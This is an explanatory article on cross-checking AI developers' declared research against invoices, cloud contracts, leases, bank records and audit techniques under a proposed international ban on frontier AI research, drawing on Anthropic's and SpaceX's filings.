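# Procurement, payroll and financial flows as cross-checks on declared AI research

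## What does it mean to check declared AI research against the money?

Checking AI research against the money means comparing what a developer tells inspectors about its work with the invoices, contracts, electricity bills and payrolls that the work produces. The idea is part of a debate about whether governments should limit some kinds of AI research, and how they could tell if a company or state broke the limit. *Restricted research* is research that an agreement or law prohibits, such as work that advances the abilities of the most capable AI systems. The *verification authority* checks compliance and employs the inspectors. The developer files a *declaration* with the authority, which is a formal statement of the developer's research activities, sites, staff and computing.

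A developer might declare that it has stopped all AI research and now only runs existing models for customers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes this as a position that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could take under a ban. Suppose the developer rents its accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, from a cloud company. Research used many of these chips, so the monthly bill should fall, but six months later it has not.

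An invented example shows what an inspector would do next. Before the ban, the developer rented 20,000 accelerators, 8,000 to serve customers and 12,000 for research. Cloud companies bill by the accelerator-hour (one accelerator available for one hour). A 30-day month has 720 hours, so serving alone should take 5.76 million accelerator-hours a month. The invoice still shows 14.4 million, which leaves 8.64 million to explain. The developer says customer traffic has grown, and its logs support 4 million hours of growth. It also signed a long contract with a minimum charge, and says 3.2 million of the hours it pays for are idle. That leaves 1.44 million hours unexplained, the equivalent of 2,000 accelerators running all month.

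Accountants call this exercise a reconciliation. They compare two records of the same activity and try to explain every difference. The unexplained part is called the residual. A residual is a reason to ask more questions, but it falls well short of proof. The missing hours might come from careless logging, from permitted research that the declaration left out, or from restricted research. A residual of zero would not clear the developer either because, as Scher notes, researchers developed many past improvements in AI methods on a handful of accelerators.

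### Why someone else's copy is worth more

Much of the developer's explanation relies on its own logs, which a company hiding research could falsify. The cloud company's invoice is harder to falsify because it is a counterparty record, the copy of a transaction that the other side holds, whether that side is a vendor, a bank, a utility or a tax office. The vendor made it mainly to get paid. To change it, the developer would need people at the vendor to falsify their own accounts and tax returns and take the legal risk for a customer. Forging the developer's own copy would not help if the inspector can see the vendor's.

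That advantage disappears if the vendor's copy reaches the inspector through the developer, so auditors use external confirmation, obtaining the evidence directly from the third party. It also disappears if the vendor is not independent of the developer. A cloud company that owns a large share of the developer is a related party, meaning a counterparty that owns, controls or has a close interest in the organisation under inspection, and it may lose as much from an honest answer as the developer would.

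With those conditions met, an inspector would check the declaration against the payments that should match it. The number of declared accelerators should equal the number the developer bought and rented, minus those it sold or scrapped. A declared data centre should have electricity bills of a plausible size, and the people on the payroll should be the people on the staff list. The inspector also has to check the vendor's sales ledger against the declaration, because the declaration won't reveal a site that the developer left out. Accelerators are dual-use goods, with both civilian and controlled uses, so a purchase on the ledger breaks no rule by itself, but it matters if the developer never declared it.

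### The ban that the records would test

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one detailed draft of such a ban. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other countries would join. The draft comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley whose staff regard superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction.

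Much of the draft concerns hardware. Training an AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations on real numbers) would be illegal, and training with more than 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with a cluster of chips that has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would have to place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

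Limits on hardware would not work for long without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 after three years, and would then fall under a cap that rules it out today. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. The draft uses "restricted research" for both prohibited work and "controlled" work that may go on under monitoring. Scher's 2026 paper uses the term only for prohibited work, which is clearer.

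Article VIII bars states from assisting prohibited research "by funding, procuring, hosting" or several other means, so a state would breach the treaty by paying for such research. To explain why the list is so long, Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in another to remotely operate chips in a third. That arrangement would probably leave a wage payment and a hosting bill, each with a counterparty outside the company's home country.

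To verify the research ban, Article IX would have each state set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and provides a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. An international division would develop methods of checking, including interviewing researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work close to them, monitoring those researchers' employment status, and stationing auditors from the United States and China inside selected high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think it may be feasible to follow a large part of the field, because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. A version of Article IX on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would track researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their jobs.

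All of these methods depend on watching or questioning people. An embedded auditor could ask for the ledgers, and employment monitoring would overlap with payroll, but Article IX does not mention invoices, bank records or tax filings. Its list of methods is open-ended ("could include but are not limited to"), so financial checks could be added without an amendment.

No agreement restricting AI research is in force as of early December 2026, and that autumn's diplomacy dealt with other matters. In November the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement and that President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Neither government has explained how anyone would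 monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a declaration to protect AI supply chains against theft, smuggling and disruption. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended with a two-year extension and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In September six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

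Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their draft does not exist. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, states would approach it in steps, if at all. Each country would first track its own chips and research. The two powers would then periodically disclose the capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems, and negotiated limits would come later. In that sequence, states would declare hardware before there was any ban on research, and inspectors could learn to reconcile the declarations while a discrepancy still had little consequence for anyone.

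### Three kinds of violator

Scher's paper considers three actors who might break a research ban. They differ a good deal in what their spending would reveal.

A covert state project is the hardest case. Scher imagines a secret programme with excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centres, whose existence the verification authority may not suspect. Such a project files no declaration, so there is nothing to compare with financial records. The state may also control the bank, the utility and the tax office, and then only foreign sellers' records remain independent of the violator. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This is plausible for chips from the few large manufacturers, but much less so for a country that makes its own.

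Financial checks are a natural fit for known companies. Scher's examples are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, which he describes as highly competent at AI development and generally law-abiding. They have auditors, landlords, cloud contracts and thousands of pay slips, and the treaty would require them to declare themselves. To continue restricted research, such a company would have to hide it from its suppliers or persuade them to lie.

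Rogue academics and poorly funded researchers spend too little to stand out. A few accelerators rented with a credit card look like any student's project. Reconciling declarations with spending won't find these researchers either, because they have declared nothing. Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find an entirely new approach to AI.

So the method suits known companies, but Scher sees the greatest danger elsewhere. He calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are the best ways to find covert projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated review of code and of what AI models are asked to do. To be worth checking, financial records would have to add something to those reviews.

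### What others have proposed

Very little has been published on using financial records to check declared AI research. An early paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), reviews ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, and covers financial intelligence in a few sentences. Governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, watch payments to known chip makers and compare the results with customs data. The precedent is the American system in which banks file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. In one case from the early 2010s, a bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized over $100 million.

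The analogy with bribery is loose. In a bribery scheme the payment itself is the crime, and bank staff have long practice in spotting odd payments. Buying accelerators is legal and common, so a bank that flagged these purchases would be flagging ordinary business unless it also knew what the buyer had declared. Wasil and colleagues name shell companies as the obvious way to evade detection. They also class financial intelligence among the methods a government can use without the consent of the country it suspects, so it can be used to look for undeclared activity from outside.

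Their passage on energy comes closer to reconciliation. They note that economists have compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and taken the discrepancies as a sign that the official figures were too high. This checks a self-reported figure against a record from a different source. It has the usual weakness that a gap could equally mean the economy had moved towards industries that need less energy.

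Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms covers financial evidence in one sentence. Under intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets, he writes that states might use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals or hiring. Recordkeeping is a separate entry, which he ranks tenth of twelve in priority for declared organisations. They would have to keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing work, and hand over selections on request. He judges this easier to introduce than embedded auditors but weaker as evidence. It is weaker largely because the organisations write the records themselves. Scher recognises this and suggests testing the records against outputs that inspectors can verify, such as product releases. He does not suggest testing them against the rental contracts that intelligence agencies would look for, although recordkeeping and financial intelligence would complement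 each other.

The MIRI draft proposes a reconciliation of chips rather than money. Under its appendix on locating hardware, authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors and compare them with the clusters that owners have declared. Foreign inspectors would see samples of the sales data. Scher and colleagues rate the comparison as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but say authorities cannot rely on it for clusters of 100 or fewer. These ratings are their own judgement, which they have not tested.

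### From a payment to a purpose

Sales records of that kind can show whether the declared inputs existed and whether the developer left any out. Counterparties are strong witnesses on this point because they delivered the goods. Estimating how much computing the inputs provided takes two more steps. Converting an invoice in dollars to accelerator-hours requires the price, and converting accelerator-hours to FLOP requires the type of chip and a guess at how heavily it was used. Each conversion adds uncertainty to the estimate.

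It is harder still to check what the developer used the computing for. Companies put the same accelerators to several uses, perhaps serving customers by day and running experiments by night, and then split the bill using a cost allocation, a rule for dividing a shared cost. The developer chooses that rule and keeps the figures behind it. The MIRI draft leaves this question mostly to technical means. The options in its Article VII include having the data centre's operator declare each job, and re-running declared jobs to see whether the results match. In the invented case, the cloud company can confirm that it supplied 14.4 million accelerator-hours, but it would have sent the same invoice whether the unexplained 1.44 million went to answering customers' questions or to a new way of training models.

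## What purchases, contracts and bills does an AI developer leave, and who else holds a copy?

Every accelerator a developer buys or rents leaves records with other companies. The seller keeps an invoice, the landlord keeps a lease, the electricity company keeps meter readings, and banks record the payments. Some of these records are created years before the computing takes place, and others only after the year of the computing has ended.

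Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is the best current example because it has had to publish its accounts. On 26 October 2026 it submitted its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. A prospectus describes a company's business and finances to investors who might buy its shares. It amended the prospectus on 2 and 10 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

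### The records behind each purchase

Chip makers such as Nvidia often sell to server builders and distributors, who then sell to the developer or to a cloud company. Each sale produces an invoice, and the delivery note may list serial numbers. When the hardware crosses a border, the importer also files a customs declaration giving the type of goods, their value and the importer's name, usually within days, so customs officers can tell an inspector about an imported server soon after it arrives. The chip maker's ledger may show only a distributor, so the inspector has to follow the chips through every resale, using distributors' records like those the MIRI draft would collect.

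A developer that rents computing signs a contract and receives invoices, typically monthly. The cloud provider has copies of both, along with the usage logs behind the bills. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its contracts would show an inspector how much computing it plans to have, and its invoices would show how much it had last month.

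Data-centre leases can give even earlier warning. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a lease that the data-centre company TeraWulf reported to the SEC in July 2026. Anthropic will rent about 401 megawatts of capacity at Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years, and TeraWulf will deliver it between late 2027 and early 2028. The filing revealed the site more than a year before Anthropic could run anything there. Lenders usually see such leases too, because the landlord borrows against the rent.

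Electricity companies meter large sites continuously and bill monthly. They bill whoever runs the building, which may not be the developer. In May 2026 Anthropic took over the full capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX owns the site, so an inspector searching a utility's accounts for Anthropic's name would probably not find it. At a data centre with its own generators, the gas supplier's bills would be more useful.

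Developers also pay outside firms to write and grade training examples, license text, and test models. These invoices are small next to the computing bill, and many of the vendors are private companies that publish no accounts, so an inspector would need the power to demand their records. This could be worthwhile because the orders describe the work. A vendor that graded thousands of answers from an unreleased model knows the model exists, unlike the electricity company. Traces of the data trade occasionally become public. Cape Fear Advisors found a note in News Corp's quarterly report about money News Corp may receive from the settlement of a class action against Anthropic, in which its publishing subsidiary HarperCollins is a class member.

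Banks and tax offices see all of these purchases, but in less detail. A bank knows the payer, payee, amount and date as soon as the money moves, though seldom what it bought. Tax offices generally receive annual totals months after the year ends. Some countries, however, including China, require sellers to issue invoices through electronic systems that give the tax office a copy almost at once.

### What other companies' filings reveal

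Outsiders knew a good deal about Anthropic's suppliers before it published its accounts. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, all by other organisations. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings, but suppliers filed some of the rest.

Google and Amazon, the largest suppliers, disclosed the least. Their filings included their deals with Anthropic only in larger totals, such as Google's backlog of cloud orders, while TeraWulf described its lease in detail. Companies report what matters to their own shareholders, and a contract that would transform TeraWulf is a modest part of Amazon's business. CoreWeave, a cloud company, announced a deal with Anthropic in a press release, and news outlets reported that it was worth $6.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors searched CoreWeave's 2026 SEC filings and found no mention of Anthropic.

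A company can also name a customer in one document and leave the name out of another. Broadcom, a chip company, guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a vehicle that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom calls the beneficiary "a customer" in its SEC filing but names Anthropic in its press release. An inspector who relied on public filings would overrepresent small suppliers and have to work out some of the names. An inspector with a legal right to see Amazon's and Google's ledgers would have neither problem.

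### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Its cost of revenue, which is the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $1.02 billion in the first period and $2.38 billion in the second. These figures come from the prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers therefore accounted for at most 44% of compute and infrastructure spending in the first period and 27% in the second.

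The rest of the breakdown is an estimate by Tom's Hardware, which puts the cost of free access to Claude at no more than $640 million in the first half of 2026. That would leave at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic treats its computing as one pool shared by all workloads and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

Anthropic's third-quarter numbers fit the earlier ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier, which implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves roughly $9.8 billion for the third quarter, close to the $10 billion given in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. This agreement suggests the arithmetic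 is right, but it adds no independent evidence, since all of the numbers came from Anthropic.

More outside parties can attest to the main supply contracts. The table below follows Tom's Hardware's summary of the October prospectus, except for Google's figure, which comes from the 2 November amendment. The amendment raised that figure from $114.5 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). TPUs (tensor processing units) are accelerators that Google designs.

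| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | About $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
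| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including its own Trainium chips | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud, with Nvidia chips | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | After an uncorrected breach, or for capacity Microsoft does not deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | After a breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets |
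| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | After a breach or missed delivery; for $34.9bn of it, also if Lambda does not secure a building in time |

Anthropic also expects to spend $125–150 billion on TPUs for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and more than $20 billion with the chip maker AMD. It has no fixed dollar commitment for either.

The words "at least" in the table would matter to an inspector because Anthropic owes Google and Amazon the minimum even if it uses none of the capacity. If a research ban came into force tomorrow, those bills would stay high for years, so a high bill would be weak evidence of continued research. If a developer said it was paying for idle hours, as in the invented example, the cloud company could confirm the minimum charge from its contract and the idle hours from its usage logs.

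Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports that about $70 billion of the earlier total falls due within 12 months. The seven contracts in the table add up to about $644 billion, which leaves roughly $250 billion of the earlier total in commitments outside the table. This estimate is rough because the table mixes minimums with ceilings. Deals with smaller cloud companies would explain little of the difference, since the CoreWeave deal and a $1.8 billion contract with Akamai, which Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* reports, total under $9 billion.

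Data-centre leases probably make up more of the total. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that much of it relates to Anthropic Direct, the company's programme for building its own dedicated infrastructure. An inspector would ask for the full list of leases and then look for each landlord's copy.

A commitment is also a poor guide to how much computing a developer has today. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, finds that $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be terminated, often because a supplier still has to find financing or a building. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that sum by the end of September 2027.

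### Checking Anthropic against SpaceX

The SpaceX contract is a rare case in which both sides have published terms. SpaceX released its prospectus on 20 May 2026, and Willison (2026) reproduces the relevant passage. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total in its headline.

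Five months later, Anthropic's prospectus described payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all of the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The monthly payment was two and a half times the amount in SpaceX's document. The maximum total was $120.5 billion.

A change of contract explains the difference. Anthropic disclosed that it signed and amended its agreements with SpaceX between May and October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). In September, Reuters reported an intermediate total of $84.5 billion from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The exit terms also changed. Cape Fear Advisors estimates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) that the terms SpaceX described in June would have let either side give notice from about August 2026. Under the October terms, the earliest date for notice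 is January 2027.

An inspector who compared SpaceX's May document with Anthropic's October one without checking the dates would have reported a false discrepancy of $1.85 billion a month. Other contracts changed nearly as quickly. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft was $31 billion in the draft prospectus, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in the newsletter thezvi, and $44.9 billion in the published version.

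The higher fee in the revised contract could reflect more chips, newer chips or a higher price per chip, so an inspector counting accelerators would need the contract itself. On 29 May, SEC staff asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the Anthropic agreement as a material contract, meaning one important enough for investors to read in full. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX based its case for not filing it on the 90-day exit.

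SpaceX's quarterly results allow a second check, this time of money that has changed hands. The company had revenue of $14.58 billion from July to September (Khaleej Times, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026). It attributed 34.5% of that, about $5.03 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing one person familiar with the matter (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, 2026).

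Three months at the May rate would have cost $3.75 billion, so almost $1.3 billion is still unexplained. The amendments are the likely cause, because Anthropic was paying different fees while SpaceX added capacity. Confirming this would require the monthly invoices.

Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the same quarter. This may be the same $5.0 billion, reported by the buyer, since a contract with a 90-day exit could well count as short-term. But the two figures could also match by chance. Anthropic may have had other short-term suppliers, or may class the SpaceX agreements differently because they run into 2029. A bank's list of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would quickly settle the question.

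### When the supplier has a stake in the developer

Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and own parts of it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may add up to $15 billion, while Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. That makes them related parties, for which auditors have special rules.

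Such suppliers still have reasons to tell the truth. They are audited public companies, and they compete with Anthropic's models and might not mind seeing Anthropic caught. They seem more likely to give slow or narrow answers than forged ones.

A supplier can also depend on a developer without owning any of it. If Customer B is Anthropic, Musk's company now gets a third of its revenue from Anthropic, although he seemed to have little wish to protect it in February 2026, when he called Claude "misanthropic and evil."

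Payments are also harder to interpret when a supplier finances the developer. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. Amazon lends to Anthropic through convertible notes, loans that the lender can swap for shares. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in such notes at the end of June 2026, and more credit becomes available as Amazon delivers computing.

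When a supplier invests in a developer that is also its customer, the bank has a record of the money going each way if both sides pay in full, but only of the difference if they offset their debts. Some investors pay for their shares with credits that the developer can spend on the investor's cloud, and then the bank may have no record. The cloud company's usage logs would still show the computing. An inspector should ask for the accelerator-hours that the supplier delivered as well as the money that it received.

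In other arrangements, a third company buys the chips and rents them to the developer. Two such companies serve Anthropic. The Broadcom-backed Big Sky raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. The chip seller's records therefore list a buyer that does no AI research, and inspectors would have to ask every such buyer who uses the hardware.

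Resellers cause a similar problem on the sales side. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. To check a claim by Anthropic that customer traffic explained a large computing bill, an inspector would need sales records from the same companies that supply its computing, two of which are also among its largest investors.

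### One dominant supplier, or none

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show how much of the evidence one company can hold. OpenAI has not filed them publicly, but the journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified his figures, which Cape Fear Advisors summarises. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Microsoft received roughly $17 billion, close to half of all costs, including about 81% of the cost of revenue. Microsoft was also a major shareholder, with a stake worth about $135 billion in November 2025, according to tportal.

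This concentration helps an inspector, since one request to Microsoft would cover nearly half of what OpenAI spent. However, a wrong answer from Microsoft would make nearly half of the check unreliable. The inspector could also examine Microsoft's own chip purchases and electricity bills, but Microsoft buys for many customers at once and its suppliers can't tell which chips OpenAI used.

Records are split further when developers supply their own computing. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and has other companies house them in dedicated data centres, so a chip lease and a building lease, held by different companies, replace a single cloud invoice. The chip owner and the landlord can each confirm their own lease, but neither needs to keep usage logs like a cloud company's, so Anthropic may have the only record of how many hours the chips ran.

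Some AI developers supply their own computing. Google designs its own accelerators and owns data centres, and SpaceX said in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5, its own AI model, at Colossus II, one of the sites where it rents computing to Anthropic. Nobody sends SpaceX an invoice for the hours it spends on Grok. Nvidia can confirm how many chips it sold to SpaceX, and the electricity company can confirm how much power the site drew, but neither knows how SpaceX divided the site between its own research and its customers. An inspector who knows the site's total capacity can use the customers' invoices to subtract what SpaceX billed to Anthropic and others. The remainder was either idle or available for SpaceX's own work.

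## How do accountants test whether spending matches what an organisation says it did?

Accountants test spending in two directions. They can start from the organisation's ledger, its own list of transactions, and look for what each entry paid for. This tests existence, and it finds payments for goods that never arrived or wages for "ghost" employees who never worked there. They can also start from an outside record, such as a supplier's invoice or a delivery note, and look for the matching ledger entry. This tests completeness, and it finds transactions the organisation left out of its ledger.

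An undeclared AI project would be an omission, so completeness matters more to an inspector. If a developer paid for a secret cluster from a bank account missing from its books, an inspector could check every entry in the ledger, find real goods behind each one, and still miss the cluster. Auditors of company accounts have more practice detecting overstatement, because companies that deceive investors usually claim more revenue and assets than they have.

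The developer might instead keep the project in its ledger under a false label, for example by booking research servers as equipment for serving customers at a declared data centre. An existence test would then be the right one, because the inspector could visit that data centre and find the servers missing.

### Matching the documents

Most large companies pay a supplier only after a three-way match. A clerk, or more often a program, compares the item, quantity and price on the purchase order, the record of what arrived, and the supplier's invoice. Suppose a developer orders 500 servers with eight accelerators each. Its data centre logs the arrival of 400, but the supplier bills for 500 and the developer pays in full. The inspector would ask where the other 800 accelerators are. The supplier may have billed early, a shipment may be late, or the supplier may have sent the other 100 servers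 to a site that the developer never declared. In that last case, the supplier's shipping records would give the address.

To test whether the developer's ledger and declaration are complete, the inspector can pick 50 deliveries from the supplier's shipping records and look for each one in both. Rented accelerators have no delivery note, so the inspector would check that the contract, the cloud company's usage log and the invoice match.

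In an ordinary three-way match, the developer writes two of the three documents, and people who commit fraud often forge paperwork. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases from its members every two years. In the 2,402 cases covered by ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 39% of the frauds involved creating false paper documents and 33% altering genuine ones. In 7%, the fraudster tampered with a reconciliation.

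### Asking the other side

Auditors can get around forged paperwork by checking directly with the supplier or bank, a method called external confirmation. The American rules for it are in *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

The auditor chooses which items to check and finds someone outside the company who knows about them. The auditor sends a confirmation request directly to that person, who replies directly to the auditor. If the reply comes from a different address, or arrives without a signature or a copy of the original request, someone may have intercepted it. If the person replies to the company by mistake, the auditor asks for the reply again. A spoken answer alone does not count as a reply. Many auditors send requests through an electronic intermediary, but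 they may not use one whose controls the company can override.

The wording of the request affects how reliable the answer is. An inspector could ask a cloud company to agree that it supplied 5 million accelerator-hours to a developer in March, and a busy clerk might tick the box without checking. If the form leaves the number blank, the clerk has to look it up and may write 6.2 million. According to the PCAOB, blank forms may produce more reliable evidence, but fewer people may return them. The weakest type of request asks for a reply only if the supplier disagrees, so no reply could mean that the supplier agrees or that nobody opened the email.

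An inspector who writes only to the suppliers on the developer's list would miss any it left off. To find these, the inspector might write to ten cloud companies, including six the developer says it does not use, and ask about every account held by the developer, its subsidiaries or anyone whose bills it pays. Banks can help too. The PCAOB suggests asking them about credit lines and guarantees as well as balances, and a guarantee could lead an inspector to a separate company that buys chips on the developer's behalf.

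Auditors can also ask about the terms of a deal. The PCAOB's examples include unwritten side agreements and "bill and hold" sales, in which the seller invoices the goods but keeps them for the buyer. A developer could own 2,000 accelerators that have never left the seller's racks. Auditors would not find them by searching the developer's buildings, but they would by asking the seller where the goods are.

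Checking spending with suppliers depends on their answering honestly. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether a supplier has a motive to mislead before choosing whom to ask, but an inspector checking Anthropic could hardly avoid asking Amazon and Google, even if they had such a motive. When a supplier does not answer, an auditor may turn to alternatives such as contracts and shipping documents. These often come from the company's own files, so the inspector has less reason to trust them.

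### Following the cash

The usual check on a bank account compares the closing balance on the bank's statement with the one in the ledger. Money that arrives and leaves within the same month does not change either balance, so this check misses it. A proof of cash also compares the month's total receipts and total payments. The accountant first removes transfers between the organisation's own accounts and adjusts for items that only the bank or only the ledger has recorded so far. The figures below are for an invented month at an AI developer, after those adjustments.

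| | Opening balance | Money in | Money out | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | $50m | $210m | $200m | $60m |
| Developer's ledger | $50m | $180m | $170m | $60m |
| Difference | $0 | $30m | $30m | $0 |

The closing balances can agree even if $30 million passed through the account without an entry in the ledger. An investor may have sent the money and the developer may have passed it on to a chip reseller. The bank's list of payments would show the reseller's name. A proof of cash can reveal a purchase that the developer left out of its books, as long as the inspector knows about the account and gets the statement from the bank. It would miss chips that a parent company bought directly.

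Tax investigators use two other methods on people whose records are missing or unreliable. In the source-and-application-of-funds method, the investigator adds up everything a person spent, saved or repaid in a year, then subtracts all known income, loans and gifts. If someone spent $200,000 and had $80,000 from known sources, the other $120,000 came from an unidentified source.

An inspector of AI research would often run this calculation the other way round. Customers and investors have their own records of what they paid a developer, so its income is comparatively easy to establish, whereas a deceptive developer would be hiding how it spent the money. Suppose a small developer received $40 million from customers and $100 million from investors in a year. It can document $45 million of wages, $40 million of cloud bills and $15 million of rent and other costs, and its bank balance rose by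 $10 million. That accounts for $110 million of the $140 million, so the inspector would ask what happened to the other $30 million.

In the net-worth method, the investigator calculates assets minus debts at the start and end of the year, adds the year's living or running costs to the increase, and subtracts declared income. Suppose a company tells inspectors that it has given up research and earned $2 million from consulting. Over the year its net worth rose from $2 million to $11 million, because it acquired $9 million of accelerators, and it spent $4 million on wages and rent. It needed $13 million for this but declared only $2 million, so $11 million is unexplained. The inspector can conclude that somebody paid for the accelerators, even without finding the payment.

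Investigators value assets at what they cost, because otherwise a rise in the market price of accelerators would look like hidden income. The weak point is usually the opening figure, the estimate of what the company had at the start of the year. If the company already had $11 million in an account the inspector missed, it received no hidden money that year. A large loan or a new investor would also explain the gap, so the inspector has to rule those out first.

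### Deals around the declaration date

A hardware declaration describes a developer on a particular date, so the developer could mislead inspectors by recording a purchase on the wrong side of that date. Auditors look for this with cut-off tests. They take the delivery notes and invoices from a few weeks before and after the date and check that the company recorded each one in the right period.

Suppose a developer has to declare the hardware it holds on 31 March. A supplier delivers 500 servers on 27 March, but the developer enters them in its ledger on 4 April and leaves them out of the declaration. An accountant can find the real delivery date in the haulage company's record. The accountant can also check payments made in April and May, since some of them will be for March deliveries. The same test could catch a cloud invoice dated December for experiments that the developer ran in January,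 after a research ban took effect.

A developer could also use genuine transactions, such as selling 2,000 accelerators to a friendly leasing company on 30 March and buying them back on 3 April, so that its declaration would be accurate on the reporting date. The PCAOB's *AS 2410*, the American standard on related parties, lists deals made just before the end of a period and reversed just after it among its warning signs.

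To identify related parties, the auditor first asks management to name them, describe who owns them and explain why the company deals with them. The auditor puts similar questions to other staff and to the board's audit committee, then has to test whether the list is complete. This includes reading the minutes of board and shareholder meetings, and the PCAOB suggests many other sources, such as shareholder registers, tax filings, lawyers' invoices, executives' expense claims and life insurance policies. If something points to a relationship that management did not mention, the auditor has to do more than ask management about it. If the relationship exists, the auditor also has to consider why it was missing from the list and whether others are missing too.

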